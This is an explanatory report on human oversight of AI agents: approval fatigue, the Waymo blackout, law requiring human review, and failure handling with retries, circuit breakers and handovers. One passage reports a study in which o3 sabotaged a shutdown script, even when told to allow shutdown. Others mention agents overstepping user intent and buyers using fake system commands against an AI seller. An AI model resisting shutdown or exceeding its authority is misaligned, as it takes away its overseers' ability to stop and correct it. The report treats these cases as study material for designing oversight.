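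The 93% approval rate alone can't show whether users are careless. If 99% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99%, and the real users would be refusing too many. At the refund desk, where the agent is right 90% of the time, the same rate would be worrying, because a clerk who approved 93 of 100 payments would let through at least 3 of the 10 wrong ones. To find out whether approval works, a team needs to measure the approval rate for bad requests separately.

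As users gain experience with an AI agent, they seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% as they gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Supervising this way saves effort, but it works only for actions that the user can still undo when she notices the mistake.

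To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic uses a classifier that approves most actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier let 17% through. That may be better than a tired user would do, but Anthropic gives no comparable figure for users. Restricting what the agent can reach is a simpler way to reduce the number of requests. An agent that can only read and change files in one folder doesn't need permission for each change there, and the remaining requests are more likely to deserve attention.

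### Do people and AI decide better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest study of whether people and AI do better together than alone. It combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before the current generation of AI systems, so it is now mainly of historical interest. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. A business that already has the AI system needs to know whether adding a person improves on it, which the comparison with people alone doesn't show.

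The average combined two opposite results. When people were better than the AI system, the two together did better than either alone, but when the system was better, adding people made the results worse. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the system is wrong. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains.

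Later results are consistent with this. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only the usual reference materials scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access to it. The researchers had written GPT-4's prompt carefully and had selected the facts for each case, which in a clinic is part of the doctor's job.

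In actual clinics, clinicians have done better with AI help than without it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covered 39,849 visits to clinics in Kenya. Clinicians whose software warned them about possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without the software. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists also found more cancers with AI support. Neither study had a group in which AI decided alone, so neither contradicts the 2024 finding.

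As models improve, there will be fewer kinds of cases that people judge better than models do. But a person can know something the model can't find out, like the clerk with the fraud register, and a more capable model doesn't remove that advantage.

### Power to change the outcome

A person can reliably block an agent's action only if software outside the agent enforces the approval requirement. A shop can instruct its agent to ask a clerk before paying, but the agent may fail to follow the instruction. The agent can't bypass the clerk if the payment service refuses any payment she hasn't approved.

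A person who can only advise the system has less power than one who controls it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote assistants answer questions from the cars and that a car may reject the answer. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned said their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but the car in Austin followed it. The freedom to reject advice is a weak protection in such cases, because the system asked for help when it was unsure of the answer.

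A person can take over only if the controls work. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department said that firefighters can ask Waymo to move a stalled car remotely, but the remote operator sometimes can't. The firefighters then have to move the car themselves.

An agent may be able to interfere with its own shutdown. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of small tasks and warned them that a script would shut down the computer partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the prompt told it to allow the shutdown. That model is now old and the situation was artificial, but however newer models behave, the switch should be somewhere the agent can't change it. For example, the shop could cancel the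 agent's password for the payment service, which also works if several copies of the agent are running.

Cancelling the password stops only new payments. Someone still has to find out which payments are on their way and which customers are waiting for half-finished refunds.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Sometimes a car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

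Waymo (2026) gave the state regulator a timeline in a filing the following month. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 p.m. | Cars meet the first dark signals and cross them without notable problems |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above the normal number, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the return of cars to depots |
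| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

Some cars stood still at intersections while waiting for a response to their requests. The filing counts 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car, by the regulator's definition, couldn't proceed without help. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some press reports misreported the stops as "more than 1,500" stalled cars, though there were only 829 cars. Waymo adds that not all the stops happened at dark signals. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company at first refused to give the regulator any figure, calling the information a trade secret.

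The city held a hearing on March 2, 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo's hotline for reporting such problems was also overloaded. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor told reporters that he eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

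Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless-car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't seem to be at fault. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because the company couldn't help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble. An earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, argue that companies should face extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

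Waymo said at the hearing that it didn't cancel trips at once because it wanted to get passengers to their destinations. That is reasonable when someone is in the car. But the company took almost an hour after the surge began to stop accepting new passengers. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which suggests it had no such alert that evening. Koopman's criticism seems right on this point.

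Waymo has also given its staff a way to mark a whole region as having a power cut, so that its cars there need to request confirmation less often. This may be the most important change, because hundreds of cars had been sending nearly the same request and the assistants had been answering them one at a time. Waymo wrote that it had introduced these requests out of caution when its service was small. Surfing Complexity's *Saturation* (2025), a software engineer's blog post, observes that a measure meant to improve safety had created a new way to fail, and that a company can't add human operators at short notice the way it can add computing power.

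Waymo says it has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. At a hearing, it promised better staffing in emergencies but would not say how many people it had added. A state law now requires driverless-car companies to connect emergency workers to a human operator within 30 seconds. In July 2026, the federal regulator told robotaxi companies to stop their cars from blocking emergency services, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026).

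### When reviewers can't keep up

A queue like this grows quickly as the reviewers near capacity. Suppose a company has ten reviewers and each case takes three minutes on average, so together they can handle 200 cases an hour. If 150 cases arrive each hour, the average wait is about 22 seconds, according to the standard formula for random arrivals and widely varying review times. At 190 an hour, it is about five minutes, even though the reviewers can still handle slightly more cases than they receive.

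Now suppose 1,000 cases arrive each hour and the reviewers can clear only 200. The queue grows by 800 an hour, so after 30 minutes 400 cases are waiting, and a case that arrives then waits two hours.

The backlog lasts much longer than the surge. If arrivals fall back to 150 an hour after those 30 minutes, the reviewers can clear only 50 old cases an hour and need eight hours to finish them. Doubling the staff at that point would let them clear 250 old cases an hour and finish in about an hour and a half.

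The reviewers could also keep up with 1,000 cases an hour by spending 36 seconds on each one instead of three minutes. The company's records would look excellent, with no queue and every case approved by a person. A company should therefore watch the time per review as well as the length of the queue.

A system that is waiting for a person should do more than wait. A refund agent that is holding a payment can tell the customer how long the review will take and, if the clerk hasn't answered by a set time, give store credit up to a limit. A car that is waiting for help should move to a place where it blocks nobody, if it can do so safely. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably doesn't qualify as level 4, the level at which a car must handle its own failures.

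The company can also shorten the queue. If 800 of the 1,000 cases raise the same question, one person can answer it for all of them, leaving 200, the number the reviewers can handle in an hour. A wrong answer would then affect all 800 cases, so that person should spend more than three minutes on it. If the cases have nothing in common, the reviewers should take those where a review saves the most, and the system should use a fallback for the rest immediately instead of after a two-hour wait.

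The order in which assistants answer requests can matter too. Smith suspects that companies have poor methods for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, though he calls this speculation. He noticed some robotaxis blocking others in pictures of the power cut. An assistant who answered requests strictly in order of arrival could tell a car to go while the car in front was still waiting for an answer.

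### Where the law requires a person

For some decisions, the law determines whether a person must be involved, regardless of the expected benefits and drawbacks. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, staying aware of automation bias, ignoring or reversing their output, and stopping them safely. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

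These duties are close to the conditions about information, judgement and power, although the article doesn't say how much time an overseer should have. It generally doesn't require a person to approve each decision, but when a system remotely identifies people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are some exemptions for police and border authorities.

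The duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The earlier date covers uses listed in the AI Act, such as hiring, and the later one covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's example is the refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. If the basis is a contract or the person's agreement, the person can demand that a human review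 the decision, and can also give their side and contest the result.

In September 2026, California adopted a narrower rule that bans employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. The effect of all these laws depends largely on what counts as a person's involvement. A manager who clicks "confirm" on a list of 200 dismissals is involved, but it's hard to say that the manager made those decisions.

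### Whether a required check can be empty

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that most require oversight that people can't reliably provide. Automation bias makes reviewers miss the errors they are supposed to catch, and they sometimes override the system when it is right. Green also argues that requiring oversight is itself harmful, because it lets an agency adopt a faulty system on the grounds that a person will correct it, then blame that person when something goes wrong. He proposes that agencies should have to justify using the system at all, and show that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it.

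Defenders of human review can reply that the law doesn't have to accept a token check. European data-protection authorities say in their guidance on Article 22 that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice also ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A bank therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee pass on the result.

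Another reply is that reviewing appeals is different from approving everything in advance. Suppose an agent refuses 1,000 refunds and 100 of the refusals are wrong. A clerk who checks all of them finds one mistake in every ten cases and may stop looking carefully. If half of the wrongly refused customers appeal, along with 5% of the others, a clerk who reviews only appeals gets 50 justified ones and 45 unjustified ones, so more than half of her cases contain a mistake. The customers may also send evidence the agent never had.

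The other 50 wrongly refused customers get nothing from this, and they may have the least time or confidence to complain. Green's objection is strongest against fast approval of every output, where the evidence on automation bias applies most directly, and weaker against appeals, because the reviewer has new information and a good reason to expect mistakes. A legislator who wants human review to change outcomes would do better to guarantee a well-staffed appeal than to require a signature on every decision, at least where a later correction can still repair the harm.

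## Ordering the responses and limiting them

The usual sequence is to retry, then fall back, then bring in a person. AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* recommends a version in which the system first classifies the failure, then retries transient faults, uses a fallback for lasting ones, and sends people only the cases that neither can fix.

This order makes sense when each step costs more than the one before. Suppose response A costs c_A and settles the case with probability p_A, and response B costs c_B and settles it with probability p_B. Trying A first costs c_A + (1 − p_A)c_B on average, and trying B first costs c_B + (1 − p_B)c_A. A should therefore come first when

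c_A/p_A < c_B/p_B.

The system should start with the response that has the lowest cost per success. If a retry costs $0.10 and works 70% of the time, it costs about $0.14 per success. A fallback that costs $1 and works half the time costs $2 per success, and a clerk who always settles the case costs $4. But if the fault is lasting and a retry works only 2% of the time, the retry costs $5 per success, more than the clerk, so the system should skip it.

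The rule doesn't account for time, and it assumes that a failed step does no harm, that the system notices the failure, and that one step's failure doesn't make the next more likely to fail.

### When to skip steps

| Situation | First response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The next action is irreversible | Approval or a strict check before the action | No later step can undo it |
| The agent lacks authority | Escalation to someone who has it | A retry or a different model doesn't change the agent's permissions |
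| The fault is known to be lasting | Fallback | Retries waste time and money |
| Harm will come before a person can respond | Fallback or safe stop, then a person | The person can still deal with what is left |

Tallam recommends sorting actions in advance by whether the system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last kind. At the refund desk, the agent could look up orders freely but would need approval to send a large payment.

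Software can check whether an action is authorized before it takes effect. Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, put such a check between an AI seller and a simulated marketplace. The check could approve, revise, block or escalate each proposed action. They tested it against 50 invented buyers who used tactics such as emotional pressure and false system commands. With the check in place, the share of negotiations with an unsafe action fell from 88% to 0%, and the share that ended in an acceptable deal rose from 12% to 96%.

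The result of zero unsafe actions follows partly from the test's design, because the software enforced the same limits that defined an unsafe action. The "escalation" was usually a fixed correction. For example, if the seller offered $85 and its minimum was $90, the software changed the offer to $90. The test therefore supports checking authority in software, but it didn't measure what happens when a case goes to a person.

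AWS warns that when a fault is lasting, pointless retries delay the person who could fix it. The order of the last two steps, stopping and calling a person, matters most when time is short. If a faulty agent sends a wrong payment every minute and the clerk takes ten minutes to respond, software should stop the payments before it calls her.

### What reaches people when the other steps fail

Suppose a company has 1,000 failures an hour. Retries clear 70% of them, and the fallback clears half of the rest.

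| Cases per hour | Ordinary hour | Hour with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cleared by retries | 700 | 0 |
| Cleared by the fallback | 150 | 0 |
| Left for people | 150 | 1,000 |

The ten reviewers in the earlier queue example can clear 200 cases an hour, so they could handle the 150 cases. But if the order database starts returning corrupted records, a retry and the backup model would both read the same corrupted record, and all 1,000 cases would reach the reviewers.

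The average number of cases does not show this danger. If failures share a cause in one hour out of 100, people receive an average of 158.5 cases an hour, which ten reviewers could handle. The hour with the shared cause would need 50 reviewers, and probably more, because a shared cause may also increase the number of failures.

Shaikh found a milder form of shared failure between two language models on 257 short programming tasks. The larger model failed 19% of all tasks but 44% of those the smaller one failed (43 of 97). If the failures had been independent, the larger model would have failed about 18 of the 97.

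The company therefore needs either enough reviewers for the hour when the other steps fail together, or a safe default for the cases the reviewers can't reach. Keeping 50 reviewers ready for one hour in 100 is expensive, so a default is usually the better choice. The default must not depend on whatever has failed. A store-credit rule that reads the price from the corrupted database would give the wrong amounts. The company could instead hold each payment, tell the customer when to expect an answer, and have the reviewers handle the 200 most urgent cases.

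### Retries inside retries

Retries can also multiply when several layers of a system each make them. Suppose an agent calls a tool, the tool calls a service, and the service calls a database. If the agent, tool and service each make up to three attempts, one request can produce 27 database calls (3 × 3 × 3). Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives an example with four attempts per layer, which can produce 64 calls.

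*Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit for the average number of calls:

((1 − pⁿ⁺¹)/(1 − p))ᵈ,

where p is the chance that an attempt fails, n is the number of retries at each layer and d is the number of layers. With two retries at each of three layers, the limits are:

| Chance that an attempt fails | Average calls per request, at most |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 |
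| 50% | 5.4 |
| 90% | 19.9 |
| 100% | 27 |

Nested retries add little traffic while failures are rare, so a team may not notice them until an outage. Some may also be in code the team didn't write. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026) describes one popular framework that relies on OpenAI's software kit, which retries three times by default, and another that has its own retry loop. A gateway between the application and the model provider can add more retries, which the application's own measurements miss because they show only its calls to the gateway.

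*LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of web-search agents, documents its retry layers clearly. Model requests have a retry setting of five, a malformed reply gets up to three attempts at repair, a failed process gets up to two attempts, and a saved run can resume up to three times. These numbers don't simply multiply, because the layers handle different errors. When a web call fails, the software shows the error to the agent rather than retrying automatically.

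Some loops have no limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports 68 confirmed cases of potentially endless loops in 47 of 6,549 agent projects scanned. In one case, a planning program kept requesting a plan from a language model until it received one in a readable format, so it would run forever if the model never produced one.

In an experiment in *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026), new requests to an overloaded language-model server fell to 60% of its estimated capacity, but the server didn't recover during the 12 minutes observed. Retries kept refilling its queue, even though clients told the server when they gave up on a request.

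Letting only one layer retry, as Google's engineers do, stops retries from multiplying across layers, but many separate agents may still retry at once. *FailureAtlas* (2026) simulates 100 agents that switch together to a provider with a limit of 15 requests a minute. Even if the agents took turns perfectly, the provider would need almost seven minutes to accept one request from each. If every agent retried once a second, they would send 6,000 requests a minute. The agents need backoff with jitter and a shared way to learn that the provider can't take more work.

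### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker gives them that. It is a program that sits between clients and a service and temporarily blocks calls after too many failures. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states. With some invented settings, they could work as follows:

| State | What happens to a call | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | It goes through, and the breaker counts recent failures | 20 failures within 30 seconds open the breaker |
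| Open | It fails at once without reaching the service | After 60 seconds, the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | The breaker lets through a few trial calls | Five successes in a row close the breaker, and any failure opens it again |

While the breaker is open, the agent can go straight to its fallback, so later cases benefit from what the first 20 failures showed. The retry code has to recognise when the breaker has refused a call, or it will keep retrying calls that the breaker blocks.

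Requiring more trial calls to succeed makes the breaker less likely to close while the service is still failing, but more likely to stay open after the service has recovered. If the service still fails half the time, the breaker has a 50% chance of closing after one trial call, but only a 3% chance if five must all succeed. If a healthy service fails 2% of calls, at least one of five trials fails about 10% of the time, which keeps the breaker open for another minute unnecessarily.

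A timer that is too short keeps the breaker switching between open and half-open, while one that is too long makes the breaker block a service that has already recovered. Microsoft suggests starting with a few seconds and extending the wait to a few minutes if the fault continues. An administrator should also be able to open or close the breaker by hand. Independent services need separate breakers, since otherwise a fault in one can block calls to the others.

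A breaker that counts only error messages won't trip when an agent makes wrong decisions without producing any. The shop could have the breaker also count refunds that fail a check. The shop would then need to check the trial cases especially carefully, perhaps by having the clerk decide them too, before letting the agent work alone again.

### One budget for the whole case

A circuit breaker protects a service, but a single case can still use too much time or money if each step has only its own limits. Three retries, two fallbacks and a review may each be reasonable but together take longer than the customer can wait. Giving each case one budget for time, money and attempts, shared across all its steps, prevents this.

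Suppose that, to handle a refund, the shop allows 15 minutes, $6 and eight calls to outside services. Of that, it reserves 10 minutes, $4 and one call for the clerk.

| | Time | Money | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for the case | 15 min | $6.00 | 8 |
| First attempt and two retries | −1 min | −$0.30 | −3 |
| Fallback | −2 min | −$0.50 | −2 |
| Reserved for the clerk | −10 min | −$4.00 | −1 |
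| Left before the agent must hand over | 2 min | $1.20 | 2 |

Without the reserve, the agent could spend 14 minutes on its own attempts and leave the clerk one minute to decide. Software outside the agent should track this budget, and any helper agents should share it instead of starting with their own.

Google uses the same principle for time limits. If the first server has 30 seconds and uses 7 before calling a second, it passes on a limit of 23 seconds. If the second server uses 4 before calling a third, it passes on 19. If each server set its own fixed limit instead, one might keep working after the original client's request had timed out.

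The designer also has to decide what happens when the time runs out. In Tallam's scheme, a paused action can resume after its time limit, but a deferred action that reaches its deadline gets a new decision, often another pause or an escalation. The second rule is safer for a refund, which shouldn't go through just because a clerk didn't respond.

### Asking for help before the budget runs out

An agent shouldn't use its whole budget on an attempt that is clearly failing. Shaikh treats asking for help as a stopping problem. After each step, a small model either hands the task to a larger one or uses more of its budget on another step, which may show more clearly whether the attempt is succeeding.

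The system keeps an estimate of the small model's chance of success and updates it with signals such as the model's uncertainty about its next word. Suppose the chance is 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and a new signal is twice as common in failed runs as in successful ones. The odds fall to 0.75 to 1, a chance of about 43%. Because a model can assign high probability to wrong output, the system has to learn from past runs how common each signal is in failures and successes.

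Shaikh used a simulation with 40 steps to compare the simple threshold from the section on expected cost with the full solution, which also considers waiting for another signal. An error cost 1, a step 0.002 and a handover 0.15:

| Policy | Right answers | Handed over | Cost of computing | Total cost, errors included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 60.1% | 0% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
| Always hand over | 90.1% | 100% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
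| Simple threshold | 93.4% | 68% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| Full solution | 96.0% | 40% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

At the first step, the simple rule hands over any case with a chance of success below 82.8%. Since the small model starts with a 60% chance, the rule handed over 62% of cases after a single signal. The full solution waits because there is so little downside to another step. Its threshold stays between 2% and 8% for most of the run and rises to 75% at the end, when no more information can arrive.

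Two of the policies beat the larger model only because the simulation made that model equally reliable on easy and hard cases. Shaikh advises readers to ignore that result. A constant threshold, tuned on the simulation, did almost as well as the full solution (95.8% right with the same amount of computing), so the more complex calculation may add little in practice.

The first real test used a constant threshold on the 257 programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% alone and the larger one 80.9%. When the system could hand a task to the larger model partway through, the pair solved 74.7% and generated about as many tokens as the small model alone. The system handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through. When it let the small model finish before deciding whether to hand over, reaching 75% took 1.41 times as many tokens as the small model alone.

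Stopping early clearly saved tokens, but the saving in money is less clear. The token count weights both models equally, although the larger one has more than four times as many parameters and costs more to run. At the start of a run, the estimates ranked successful runs above failed ones only about half the time, no better than chance, though this rose to 76% by the end. Finally, the larger model solved every task from scratch, so the test didn't examine what the small model should pass on.

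### What a handover must carry

Whoever takes over needs to know what the system has tried, what has already taken effect and what remains uncertain. A handover for a refund might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Request and deadline | The customer wants $80 back for a kettle and expects an answer by 3:15 |
| Tried | Two searches of the order database failed because of overload; the agent then found an e-mailed receipt |
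| Already took effect | The shop has marked the order as returned and told the customer to expect a refund |
| Uncertain | The agent sent the payment at 3:02 and received no reply |
| Safe next step | Look up the payment; send it again only with the saved key |
| Decision needed | Is the receipt genuine? |

If the handover left out the uncertain payment, the clerk might approve the refund and pay twice. Software should fill in the effects from the payment service's records where it can, because the agent's own account may be wrong. Tallam's architecture provides most of this information by saving an action's contents, its idempotency key and a checkpoint just before the action takes effect.

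A handover between models has to be text, because different models can't read each other's internal states. Shaikh suggests passing on the partial reasoning, intermediate results, the history of tool calls and replies, and the evidence found. The second model has to read all this, so a longer handover takes more compute. If Yang is right that failed attempts mislead later ones, the reasoning behind a failed attempt is the best part to shorten, though the error messages should stay.

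Yu and colleagues' router passes control between the fast model Jev and a larger language model, and keeps a shared history and a table of confirmed facts. Only a reply from the simulated world, not a model's own summary, can add a fact to the table. In a separate comparison, Jev alone solved 14 of 134 household tasks when it saw only the goal and the current situation, and 104 when it received the fuller record. The researchers added all the extra information at once, so the test can't show which part helped most.

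### When control should return

Control can return to the original system once the reason for the handover no longer applies. If the agent asked the clerk whether a receipt was genuine, it can continue as soon as she answers. If she has taken over the whole case, she should usually finish it, because handing it back creates another chance for mistakes. The record should always name a single decision-maker for each case, or the clerk and the agent may both pay the customer.

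Yu and colleagues' router returns control very quickly. After the larger model's one or two actions, Jev resumes without any test of whether the problem is solved, and the larger model steps in again if Jev starts another loop. These are the averages for seven larger models:

| Task | Jev alone | Jev with the router | Larger model alone | Time saved by the router | Money saved by the router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
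| Household tasks | 77.6% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 67% | 71% |
| Finding and fetching with a map | 39.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% | 31% | 31% |
| Cooking games | 54.0% | 84.1% | 94.3% | 53% | 46% |

The savings are relative to using the larger model throughout. On the first two kinds of task, brief help worked almost as well as full control. The benefit came from more than breaking the loop. In the map tasks, just making Jev choose its next-best action almost eliminated repeated steps, but success reached only 62%.

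The researchers also compared the router with a version that called the same larger model, GLM-5.3, at random for about as many actions. The router succeeded on 99% of map tasks and 86% of cooking games, compared with 74% and 75% for random help. But the random version gave the larger model only one action at a time, so some of the router's advantage may come from letting the larger model take two in a row.

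The evidence for takeovers of exactly two actions is weak. On 60 other tasks, takeovers of one, two and three actions led to 52, 53 and 50 successes, respectively. Two-action takeovers also needed the fewest requests to the larger model (833, compared with 899 for one action and 910 for three), but each setting had only one run per task.

Returning control without a test can lead to repeated takeovers. In seven household tasks that the router failed with one larger model, Jev received help 8 to 13 times before it reached the step limit. The records don't show whether the help was poor or Jev lost the progress afterwards. Limiting the number of returns would be sensible. For example, the larger model could keep control after the third takeover, though Yu and colleagues didn't test this.

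The cooking games show why irreversible actions need an earlier check. GPT-6 Astra won all 100 games alone but only 83 with the router. All 17 losses followed an irreversible action by Jev, such as ruining an ingredient, which later help could not undo.

### Deliberate triggering

An attacker may try to trigger these responses. Repeated failures can run up costs through retries, a weaker fallback may be easier to deceive, and a flood of doubtful cases can fill the review queue until reviewers rush or the default applies. To reduce what an attacker gains, the shop can set a budget for each case and restrict how much capacity one customer can use. Google, for instance, suggests allowing any one client no more than 25% of a server's working threads. The fallback should have no more authority than the main method, and payments on unreviewed cases should always be capped. Someone with many accounts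 could get around a per-customer limit, so the shop also needs a daily cap on the total store credit it gives by default.

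## Testing the responses before release and checking them in use

In the refund example, rerunning a request was worthwhile if it turned 1% of the agent's right answers into wrong ones, but not if it turned 3%. To find out which is true, the shop has to run the same past requests with and without the rerun and compare the results, because it can't tell from reading the agent's output.

### Measuring whether a response helps

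Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, turn this comparison into a simple test. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails by itself (not its chance of being right, as in earlier calculations). The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that the response turns into successes, and the disruption rate d is the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

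pr − (1 − p)d.

As with self-correction, the response helps only if it repairs more cases than it spoils. In terms of the failure rate, this condition is

p > d/(r + d).

The rerun recovers 20% of failures, so the threshold failure rate is about 5% if it disrupts 1% of successes and 13% if it disrupts 3%. The refund agent's failure rate is 10%, so the rerun would fix more responses than it breaks in the first case but not in the second.

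Vasudev and colleagues studied a critic, a second model that monitors an agent's run and intervenes when it predicts failure. Depending on the run, the critic either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again or added a warning to the agent's conversation. No person took over, so the results don't show how well a human takeover would work.

The pilot used 50 ALFWorld household tasks and Qwen-3-8B, a small model that failed about 89% of them. The interventions recovered 12% of the failures but disrupted 56% of the successes, so the threshold failure rate was 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The model's failure rate was higher than that, so intervening was justified under the test.

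The researchers then ran three agents on 202 household tasks and two question sets, HotpotQA and GAIA. They tested four versions, pairing each of the two kinds of intervention with either raw or recalibrated critic scores.

| Tasks | Agent | Success alone | Change with the best version | Change with the worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −2.3 points | −7.3 points |
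| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −25.5 | −29.3 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −4.4 | −10.0 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −3.3 | −11.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −30.0 | −34.5 |
| Household | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| Household | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| Household | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | +0.5 | −0.8 |

The 2.8-point gain is statistically significant but close to the smallest effect the experiment could detect. On the questions, no version helped any agent. Even with the best version, MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 points on HotpotQA and about 30 on GAIA.

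Yet the critic was good at predicting failure. On questions outside its training data, its AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This means that if it scored random steps from a failed run and a successful one, it would rate the step from the failed run as riskier 94% of the time.

Most of the harm came from the interruptions themselves. Every disruption on HotpotQA began in the first two steps, on questions the agent alone would have answered correctly at once. Asked when a variety show was created, Qwen-3-8B immediately had the right year, 1974, but after three interventions it searched at length and answered 2004. Interrupting at random, about as often as the critic did, gave 49% success on HotpotQA, compared with 51% for the critic and 57% for the agent alone.

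The researchers calculated that even with a perfect predictor, intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have gained just 4 to 8 points on HotpotQA. Letting the agent finish two runs and always picking the better one would have gained 7 to 11 points.

The critic had only 0.6 billion parameters. A critic with 14 billion was no more accurate, but the researchers didn't try one of the largest models. Some of their supporting figures conflict. They give MiniMax-M2.1 a ratio of disruption to recovery of 7.3, but the rates in their appendix, 35% and 12%, give about 2.9.

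A pilot of 50 tasks is small. The reported percentages are consistent with 50 tasks run three times each, with 9 of 16 successes disrupted and 16 of 134 failures recovered. Nine disruptions in 16 successes are compatible with a true disruption rate from about 33% to 77%. The refund agent would need a much larger pilot. Fifty of its requests would include only about five failures, and often wouldn't be enough to distinguish a disruption rate of 1% from one of 3%. With 1,000 requests, those rates would produce about 9 and 27 disruptions.

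A response can avoid disrupting good runs by starting only after a run has failed. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses a failed run and guides the agent through another attempt. On simulated banking tasks, this repaired 49 of 83 failures, while plain retries repaired about 22. Without that comparison, all 49 repairs would have seemed due to the guidance. The method needs a reliable sign of failure and a task the agent can safely restart, so it wouldn't suit a refund after the money has been sent.

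### Fault injection

Past cases may contain few of the failures the responses are meant to handle. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system. Fault injection causes these faults on purpose. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the method to AI agents and traces its use on live services to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of tools that deliberately caused failures.

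The shop could start with a copy of its refund desk that makes only pretend payments:

| Fault | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Delay the order database's reply beyond the time limit | The agent makes a few spaced retries, then uses a fallback, all within the case's budget |
| Partial write | Stop the agent after it marks the order as refunded but before it pays | The system finds the half-finished refund and completes or reverses it |
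| Lost reply | Make the payment, then drop the confirmation | The agent looks up the payment and doesn't pay twice |
| Missing model | Block access to the main model | The backup decides the case, and the log names the backup |
| Wrong but plausible record | Change a price in the copied database | A check stops the refund |
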